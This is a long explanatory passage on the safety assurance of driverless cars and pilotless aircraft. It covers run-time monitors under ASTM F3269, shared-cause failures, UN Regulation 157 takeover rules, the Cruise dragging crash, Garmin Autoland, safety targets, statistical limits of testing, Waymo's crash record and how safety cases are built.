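ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, turns this architecture into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It adds an *input manager*, which checks sensor data before the monitor or the backup (the *recovery function*) may use it. The input manager checks for values outside the possible range, such as a compass reading of 400 degrees, and compares separately measured quantities with the known physics of the aircraft.

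The designer sets two limits. The outer ones, the *predefined bounds*, are those the aircraft must never cross. The inner one is the *trigger threshold*, at which the monitor calls in the recovery function. ASTM describes four possible courses of events:

| Does the aircraft cross the threshold? | What the recovery function achieves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | The complex function keeps control |
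| Yes | Brings the aircraft back inside the threshold | The complex function resumes |
| Yes | Holds the aircraft between the threshold and the bounds | The recovery function keeps control |
| Yes | Cannot hold the aircraft within the bounds | The run-time assurance system has failed |

The designer must also work out the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

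*coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)*

Each *M* is the set of conditions in which one monitor works, and each *R* is the set in which one recovery function works. If a terrain monitor works everywhere but the pull-up manoeuvre is safe only above a certain airspeed, slower flight is not covered. ASTM allows the system to operate only within its coverage. With several monitors, the designer also needs rules for conflicts, such as when an aircraft has to leave its permitted area to avoid a hill.

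Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the design assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a network's mistakes could be catastrophic, those parts have to meet level A. This could offer a way around the level C ceiling on trained components if engineers can build monitors and backups simple enough for level A. An applicant in Europe would still have to agree with EASA how much relief to grant for a monitor outside the network.

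ASTM's main worked example is a ground-collision avoidance system in which the unassured function is the pilot. In a footnote, ASTM accepts that a licence is "a form of pedigree" but adds that it does not fully cover the ways people fail. The example therefore reverses the implicit assumption that the human can be trusted. Other examples still rely on a person as a backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the pilot as its second backup, and an experimental aircraft whose safety pilot is the "catch-all recovery function". A German study of cargo drones uses no human backup. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated place. This suits a small aircraft over empty land but would not work for an aircraft carrying passengers.

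### Why independence matters

Suppose a complex function makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the vehicle suffers one unhandled error in 10 million hours. Engineers can realistically test the function and the monitor separately, and so appear able to establish a combined error rate that is too low to test directly.

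Now suppose that some errors defeat the monitor through a shared cause. A low sun might blind the one camera that both the function and the monitor use. The rate becomes

*λ × [c + (1 − c) × m]*

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous errors, *c* is the share with a cause that also defeats the monitor, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the monitor misses. With *λ* at one in 10,000 hours and *m* at one in 1,000:

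| Share of errors with a shared cause | Unhandled errors |
|---|---|
| None | One in 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | One in about 5 million hours |
| 1% | One in about 900,000 hours |
| 10% | One in about 100,000 hours |

At 1%, the shared cause accounts for about ten-elevenths of all unhandled errors. Making the monitor ten times better would then improve the result by only about 9%, compared with tenfold under full independence. Meeting the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require that no more than one error in 100,000 get past the monitor for any reason.

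Engineers can estimate *m* by feeding the monitor thousands of artificial errors. Estimating *c* is harder because the shared causes that matter are the ones nobody thought to simulate. In operation, the effect of a 1% share would be seen about once in a million hours, so the evidence for independence has to come mostly from the design, such as sensors that work on different physical principles and separate power supplies and data sources. Human pilots have weaknesses as monitors, but they don't depend on the same camera as the autopilot.

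The calculation also assumes that the backup always works and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor raised one every 100 hours, and each resulting manoeuvre had a 1 in 100,000 chance of hurting someone, false alarms alone would cause harm once in 10 million hours, as often as the unhandled errors in the table's first row.

The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms so seriously that they ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system is also not allowed to act if a supporting subsystem has failed. That rule is sensible when a pilot is flying, but on an aircraft with no pilot it would remove the last protection when something had broken.

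### Handing over on the road

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which let a driver look away from the road on motorways and similar roads. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a *transition demand*. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the car must then shut off any built-in display that the driver was using for something else. If the driver does not respond properly, the system must be able to stop the car through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The stable state this manoeuvre is meant to reach, such as being stopped at the roadside, is called a *minimal risk condition*.

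The first version of the regulation applied only up to 60 km/h, a speed at which a motorway car is usually in a traffic jam, where drivers expect stationary vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres per second, so the slowest driver in the takeover experiment described earlier, who needed nearly 26 seconds, would have travelled more than 900 metres before taking over. The system has to drive safely over that distance, even if a fault triggered the takeover demand.

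At Level 3 the automated system is already the last resort, and the driver's response mostly prevents an unnecessary stop. At Level 4 there is no driver to take over. In a European Commission working draft (2021) on rules for automated shuttles, one reviewer asked whether to delete the transition demand, the system's request for a takeover, because it implies a driver. Another asked whether it should become a request to a control centre, which would mean relying on a person again, but remotely.

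Without a fallback user, the car must be able to stop safely from every situation it enters, even after one of its parts has failed. This generally requires a second means of braking and steering, with its own power supply. The car also has to plan further ahead. Before it enters a long tunnel, for instance, it has to confirm that it could still reach an acceptable stopping place if rain began at the far end or a sensor failed halfway through.

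### When stopping safely goes wrong

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer, examined the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The car dragged her because it was trying to reach a minimal risk condition and had not detected her beneath it.

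Koopman's shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), lists what went wrong before that. The software did not recognise that the car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. It lost track of her after that impact, and when it began to pull over, it did not take into account that the taxi had just run over what was probably a pedestrian. One of the taxi's cameras had her legs partly in view throughout.

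The pull-over was a backup manoeuvre, but it relied on the same picture of the surroundings, from which the pedestrian was already missing. The crash is a real example of the shared cause in the earlier calculation. Getting out of the traffic is the right response to many minor collisions, but here the taxi would have done no further harm by staying where it was. In other places stopping is dangerous, such as on a railway crossing or in a fast lane just beyond a bend. A fallback that has to choose between moving and stopping therefore needs much of the perception and judgement it was supposed to do without.

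A designer can avoid part of the problem with a cruder rule, such as never moving after a collision that may have involved a person. That rule is easier to verify, but the stopped car may block an ambulance. Koopman suggests waiting for remote staff to confirm before moving, or keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing. Either measure would probably have prevented the dragging, but would also mean relying on a human backstop again.

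### Garmin Autoland

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so it can reach its minimal risk condition only by landing on a runway, which may be a hundred kilometres away. Garmin, an American maker of aviation electronics, sells a system called Autoland for when nobody on board can fly. It takes full control, chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, and lands. Autoland won the 2020 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award. The citation, as quoted by King Air Magazine, called it the first certified autonomous system designed to fly and land an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention.

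Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reported that a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. An early AVweb report, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, wrongly said the pilot was unable to fly. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged.

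The landing is good evidence that Autoland works outside tests, but two capable pilots were there to take over if it failed. A single success is also very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

Authorities can approve an emergency landing system on fairly modest evidence of reliability because, if a lone pilot is incapacitated, the passengers will almost certainly die without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens once in a million flight hours and that an automatic landing fails once in 100 attempts. The passengers then have a 99% chance of surviving, and failed landings cause one crash in 100 million flight hours. If the same system made every landing on two-hour flights, it would crash once in 200 hours. The same reasoning applies to Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues report that its 98% reliability raised test pilots' trust in it, but that figure would be unacceptable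 if the system were the aircraft's only means of avoiding the ground.

An emergency also makes the task simpler. Controllers can clear other traffic out of the way, and the system does not need to keep to a schedule or reach the original destination. The authority then mainly wants the system not to engage when nothing is wrong, or to let a healthy pilot switch it off if it does.

These advantages shrink if a designer uses an automatic landing as the recovery function of a pilotless aircraft. The system then has to act whenever the main function fails, not just when a pilot falls ill. If the main function fails once in 10,000 hours and one automatic landing in 100 goes wrong, the aircraft crashes once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the rate allowed for an airliner. Approval as an emergency aid for a piloted aircraft would not show that the system is reliable enough for this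 role.

### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can test only what its designers were able to specify. If a network is used to find runways, a monitor could compare the network's reported position with a runway database and reject a motorway half a kilometre to the side. It could not detect a deer standing on the correct runway, because specifying what a deer looks like in a camera image is as hard as specifying what a runway looks like.

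Checking even a simple rule may depend on perception. Regulation 157, in the copy published by Lexploria, sets the minimum distance to the car in front as the speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. A monitor can calculate this minimum with one multiplication. But if the perception software has missed the nearest car, the monitor will measure the distance to the next one and report that the gap is large enough.

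Leaving the operational design domain raises the same difficulty. ASTM's architecture limits an aircraft's behaviour only within the conditions it covers, so something has to detect when the aircraft is about to leave them. Some limits are easy to measure. The European Commission's draft for shuttles called for a minimum range of vision in fog and maximum rainfall, wind and depth of standing water. But a camera network may also fail in conditions that no weather instrument registers, such as sunlight flickering through a row of bare trees.

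Developers often train a second model to catch such cases by recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", and supporters of the simplex architecture usually answer that the checker should be simple enough to verify. A learned detector is not simple and needs learning assurance of its own. The level C ceiling applies to it even if the function it protects requires level A. If the developers trained both models on the same pictures, the two may also fail on the same inputs.

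A developer can avoid the learned detector by restricting the domain until ordinary instruments can measure its limits. For a car that drives only at low speed, by day and in dry weather, a speedometer, a light sensor and a rain sensor cover much of what has to be monitored. To extend the service to wet evenings, the developer would have to show how much rain and how little light the cameras can work in when the two are combined, and the instruments may no longer be enough to detect when the car has reached that limit.

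## How safe the system must be, and how much testing can show it

After specifying the roads and weather in which a car may drive, a developer still has to establish how often it may fail under those conditions. Nobody needed that figure for the whole system while a person was in charge. Without that person, an authority has to decide how safe the whole system must be, and the developer has to show that it meets that standard.

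### Choosing a target

Aviation uses an absolute rate, a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. Regulators derived it long ago with fairly rough arithmetic. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. They then divided that rate among the roughly one hundred catastrophic failure conditions they assumed a large aircraft has. The aircraft in that record all had pilots, so the calculation already includes a crew's contribution to safety.

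Car makers more often aim for the *absence of unreasonable risk*. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, makes this the top-level goal of its safety argument, then divides possible hazards into groups and sets acceptance criteria for them. The goal has no numerical limit, so two developers with quite different crash rates could both claim to meet it.

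A third target is to be safer than the average human driver. It is the easiest to measure, because police forces and road authorities already count crashes and miles. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep. A fleet might also meet this target while shifting risk from one group to another, for example by halving deaths among car occupants but killing more cyclists.

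Britain has chosen a higher standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already judges human drivers by this standard. The department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes three options that the Law Commissions had offered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

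The department proposes that automated vehicles should have to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but no safer. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems uses the same standard. Industry respondents opposed a stricter standard because nobody had defined one that could be measured. Other respondents thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that do not get tired or drunk. In public workshops, people accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver.

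Nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive, so the system's crash rate can't be compared with theirs. Waymo has a similar problem with its ideal driver, who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. Its engineers can model how such a driver would respond in an emergency, but they can't count the miles driven this way, because real drivers are only sometimes in that state.

The British draft therefore describes behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle well, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The department reasons that vehicles which behave this way will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Driving examiners make the same inference about people, but it is weaker for software. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact version of the standard, which defines a careful and competent driver as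 someone who drives well enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

### A careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, goes furthest in turning the careful driver into numbers. A system must avoid the collisions that such a driver could have avoided. For a *cut-in*, in which another car moves into the lane ahead, the regulation offers a simulated driver who works through four steps:

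1. The driver notices the other car when it has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

If the simulated driver slows down in time, the collision counts as preventable and the automated car has to avoid it. If not, the collision counts as unpreventable, and the car only has to make it less severe. The boundary depends mainly on the gap and on how fast the rear car is closing it. These are the results on a dry road if the other car holds its speed:

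| Closing speed | Gap used up before braking begins | Smallest gap at which the driver avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 3.2 metres | 4.4 metres |
| 20 km/h | 6.4 metres | 10.0 metres |
| 30 km/h | 9.6 metres | 16.5 metres |

Suppose a car cuts in eight metres ahead while travelling 20 km/h slower. The simulated driver hits it, so the regulation would allow an automated car to hit it too. But a system that began braking after half a second would need a gap of only 6.4 metres to avoid the collision. A system that can react that quickly can therefore meet the standard without preventing every collision it could avoid.

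The original model also either does nothing or brakes hard. A careful person would probably ease off the accelerator on seeing the other car crowd the lane marking, and the regulation has since added a second model that can respond earlier and more gently. Neither model has been proven to represent human driving accurately. When researchers ran both through 38 real near-crashes caused by cut-ins, one of them generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where the drivers had avoided a collision.

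### Whether a human benchmark brings human trust back

A safety standard can use a competent person as a benchmark without assuming that one will step in. In the implied argument of human trust, the analyst expects the driver to act and lowers the assessed risk accordingly. A benchmark only sets the level of safety that the developer must show the machine reaches unaided, so it gives no reason to lower the assessed risk. A driverless car held to the careful and competent standard still gets the worst controllability rating in its hazard analysis.

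I think this reply works only if someone has measured the human.

ASSURE did so for pilots looking out for other aircraft. If regulators merely assume what a careful driver can do, the safety argument again includes an untested belief about people, and the target based on it may be too low. Human crash rates also don't account for the danger that a faulty update could cause vehicles across a fleet to make the same mistake on the same morning, which thousands of human drivers rarely do.

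### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

A large *p* makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%. Then *pn = ln 20*, which is very nearly 3, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The *rule of three* is that after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about *3 ÷ n*. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, *n* trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty.

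Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

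The answer shifts with the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatal crash rate at between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at the upper figure some 214 million miles would be enough. A single death matters more than that difference:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
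| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Driving these distances would only show that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring their fatality rate to within 20% requires recording about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. Safer cars would have to drive even farther to reach that number.

Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit takes three billion flight hours without the failure. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example, which flies three million hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many.

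### Why shortcuts to one in a billion fail

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish such low failure rates for flight software. They also concluded that developers cannot get around this by writing several versions of a program, measuring a modest failure rate for each, and multiplying the rates together. That calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming their independence at this level would take as much testing as the method was meant to save.

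In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence against independence. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, presumably because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, asked what an assessor may reasonably believe after a clean run. If the assessor begins with practically no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *s* hours without one is

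*t ÷ (t + s)*

After 10,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one, so showing an even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing. Good design could justify more confidence before testing begins, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify enough to cover so large a gap. Aviation's design assurance levels avoid the problem for ordinary software.

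*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a later attempt to count design evidence without exaggerating it. A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete starting opinion, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors rarely have one. The conservative version asks for a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no more than a tenth of the target". It then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statement. If the assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, and the target is *p*, the confidence that the system meets the target after *n* clean miles is at least

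*θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]*

With RAND's rate as the target and *ε* at a tenth of it, the method gives these distances:

| Confidence before the test | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more miles than the rule of three requires. Starting at 90% instead saves more than 200 million miles, so someone has to justify the 90% with evidence about the design. For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, an assessor who starts at 90% still needs 830 million hours of flying. The method is useful for showing how much testing design evidence can replace, but a test programme still cannot show that an aircraft meets aviation's limit.

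### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes happen often enough to measure, and Waymo has published by far the most data on them. The peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers come from its own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, which covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The Department for Transport cites its figure of an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

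Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, since they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than those of the general driving population, and its bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better brakes and sensors in newer cars explain little of the difference.

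Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They use the methods of the reviewed papers, but the new totals have not themselves gone through review:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
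| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For three crashes, the interval is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exact. Chance alone does not explain a difference that large, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark.

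### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo estimates the human crash rate by dividing the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove in the same counties. It leaves out motorways and tries to include only passenger vehicles. Counting vehicles instead of crashes matters because when two human drivers hit each other, both have had a crash. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a single company's fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it was relative to human drivers.

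Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

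The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. The benchmark therefore changes as the service expands. The human rate for injury crashes was 3.91 per million miles in Waymo's figures to March 2026 and 3.77 three months later. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but the adjustment doesn't account for time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages.

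Companies have had to report even trivial contacts by automated cars, though few people would report such contacts in their own driving (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). The three researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, read the accounts of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

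That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the back of another vehicle. They were hit from behind, and crashed with cyclists, too few times to show a difference from human drivers in either case, but Waymo's larger and more recent data show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

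Teoh and colleagues' results vary by city, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 35% in San Francisco and none in Austin, where Waymo had very few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crash, since Teoh and colleagues' injury figures for the city imply a reduction of about 76%. The human benchmarks also differ widely. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, while Waymo's current figure is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this difference, and the weighting towards busy districts probably explains much of the rest. Waymo does better than human drivers by either method, but how much better depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with.

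Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the lower injury count.

None of this carries over easily to other companies or places. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data but does not measure how often crashes happen. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo acknowledges that its current cities get no appreciable snow. The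 record also covers cars that can receive advice from remote staff, so it does not quite measure how the software performs on its own.

### Whether fatality rates can be compared yet

Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The automated system did nothing wrong, but the crash counts because human benchmarks also include crashes in which a stopped car was hit.

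Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison on city streets, where human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, or 286 million with two. At 271 million miles, a fleet could therefore show a lower rate with one fatal crash but not with two, and a result that a single crash could reverse is weak evidence.

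The requirement is probably higher. About a fifth of the human crashes in that study happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, where crashes are more often deadly, and none of Waymo's did. A benchmark that matched Waymo's roads would therefore have fewer deaths per mile. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and instead includes them in its category for serious injuries.

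### Old miles and new software

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. The company argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers have long pooled different versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it cannot establish that next month's version is safe. Waymo uses a separate process to approve new releases.

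Between March and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles, or 17 million a month. Suppose a monthly update doubled the risk of every kind of crash. Injury crashes would rise from about 11 a month to 23, which the company would soon notice. Serious-injury crashes would rise from one every five or six months to one every two or three, and the company would release several more updates before anyone could be sure of the change.

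Miles driven by an old version still provide some evidence of a new version's safety if the developer can show that the new one is no worse in the situations that matter. The developer can replay past incidents, repeat earlier tests and release the update to a few cars first. In Bayesian terms, the old record then supports a favourable prior for the new version, and the strength of that prior depends on how well engineers understand the change. A correction to a map is easier to understand than the retraining of a network. On 6 October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a new version of its Ojai vehicle, due to start carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas within weeks. The figures to June include no passenger service by that version, and the five areas they cover do not include Las Vegas.

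*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American research workshops, describes assurance as "context-dependent and not once and for all". A safety argument applies only to the conditions it was made for, and those can change even if the software does not. Other drivers may learn that driverless cars always yield, for example, and start cutting in front of them.

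### Scenarios and simulators

A developer can save a great deal of driving by testing dangerous situations directly. The crash rate is a sum over scenarios:

*crashes per mile = sum of (occurrences per mile × chance of a crash in each occurrence)*

If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles and the car crashes in one of every 10,000 such cut-ins, the scenario adds one crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low on the road would take 300 million miles without a crash. In simulation, it would take only 30,000 different cut-ins without a crash, which a simulator may be able to run overnight.

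The saving depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs, having a complete enough list, and describing each scenario well. Testers usually reduce a cut-in to a few parameters, such as speeds, gap and sideways movement, and choosing them is harder than it looks. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) discusses how to choose them and how not to. If the simulated car always holds a constant speed, the tests leave out drivers who cut in and then brake, and a system that passes every test could still fail when a real driver does this.

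Real crashes are one source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids some deadly human mistakes. But human crashes do not include the mistakes that only a machine would make, such as dragging a pedestrian its software has lost track of.

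Testers can also use simulators to generate traffic and look for failures that nobody has listed. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as the average human driver. The researchers gave the program perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the result covers its planning but not missed detections. They present the experiment as proof that their simulator can estimate crash rates, but only a comparison with the same software on real roads could show whether the estimate is right.

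Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track. Suppose they stage 100 cut-ins and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly. By the rule of three, it could still be wrong in up to 3% of similar cut-ins, and in the worst case each error would be a crash it failed to predict. The track tests alone therefore cannot support a claim of one crash in 10,000, however many simulations engineers run. Supporting that claim would take 30,000 track tests that all match the simulator's predictions, or a good physical reason to trust the simulator in untested cases. Engineers often have such a reason for brakes and tyres, but seldom for how a camera network responds to spray from a lorry.

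## Writing the safety case for a system with no human backstop

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer of a driverless car may have a million simulated cut-ins, a hundred matching runs on a test track, a detector with a measured error rate and a monitor that engineers have proved correct. None of these shows on its own that the car is safe, so the safety case sets out how they are meant to support that conclusion together.

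Industries that do not require a safety case often rely on what *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes as an "implicit safety argument". Engineers file test results and inspection reports, but nobody records why they show that the system is safe. Trust in the pilot can remain an unstated part of that argument, but anyone who writes a safety case has to state what the pilot does.

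### The parts of the argument

A small *claim* might be that a car travelling at 108 km/h on a dry road can stop within 56 metres. The *evidence* might be fifty brake tests. The *reasoning* connects the evidence to the claim. In this case, the tested cars had the same brakes and tyres as the cars on sale, so the cars on sale should stop in the same distance. An *assumption* is something the argument takes as given, such as a level road.

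A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the argument. It may contradict the claim (a car with worn tyres needed 63 metres) or weaken the support for it (the test drivers had warmed the brakes first). The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, or narrow the claim to cars with a minimum tread depth. If the developer can do neither, the doubt stays in the safety case, where an assessor can see it.

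A full safety case arranges thousands of such steps in a tree. The top claim is that the whole vehicle is safe, and each claim rests on narrower ones, down to those that rest directly on evidence.

### Where the operator hides

Hardly anyone writes "the vehicle is safe because the operator will intervene". The operator usually comes in through an ordinary-looking phrase somewhere down a branch:

| Part of the argument | Typical wording | What has to replace it |
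|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratings | "Controllable by most drivers" | A rating that gives no credit for a driver's response |
| Response to a fault | "The system alerts the operator" | A claim that the machine reaches a safe state by itself, and in time |
| Limits of use | "Not for use in heavy rain" | A claim that the machine detects heavy rain and stops using the function |
| Test results | "No collisions in 100,000 miles" | The same result without a safety driver, or an analysis of every time the driver stepped in |
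| Upkeep | "Sensors are kept clean" | Automatic detection of dirt, or an inspection with a named person responsible for it |

The second row is probably the easiest to miss, because an alert looks like a complete safety measure even though it works only if someone notices it, understands it, chooses the right action and carries it out soon enough. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to do all four. Without a pilot, the safety case needs separate evidence that the machine can do each one.

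### One claim, worked through

*Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes a pedestrian example that Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, used to illustrate how a safety case works. In his example, the vehicle manoeuvres around detected pedestrians and stops if it cannot. This was only an illustration for a webinar, but the word "detected" shows how a safety case can leave a gap, since both parts could be true of a car that hits every pedestrian it fails to detect.

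Here is a fuller version for an imaginary car, with invented figures. Its ODD is city streets with a 50 km/h limit, wet or dry, without snow or ice. The claim is that within this ODD the car fails to yield at most once in 5,000 encounters with pedestrians at crossings without traffic signals. Yielding means that the pedestrian never has to stop or hurry.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
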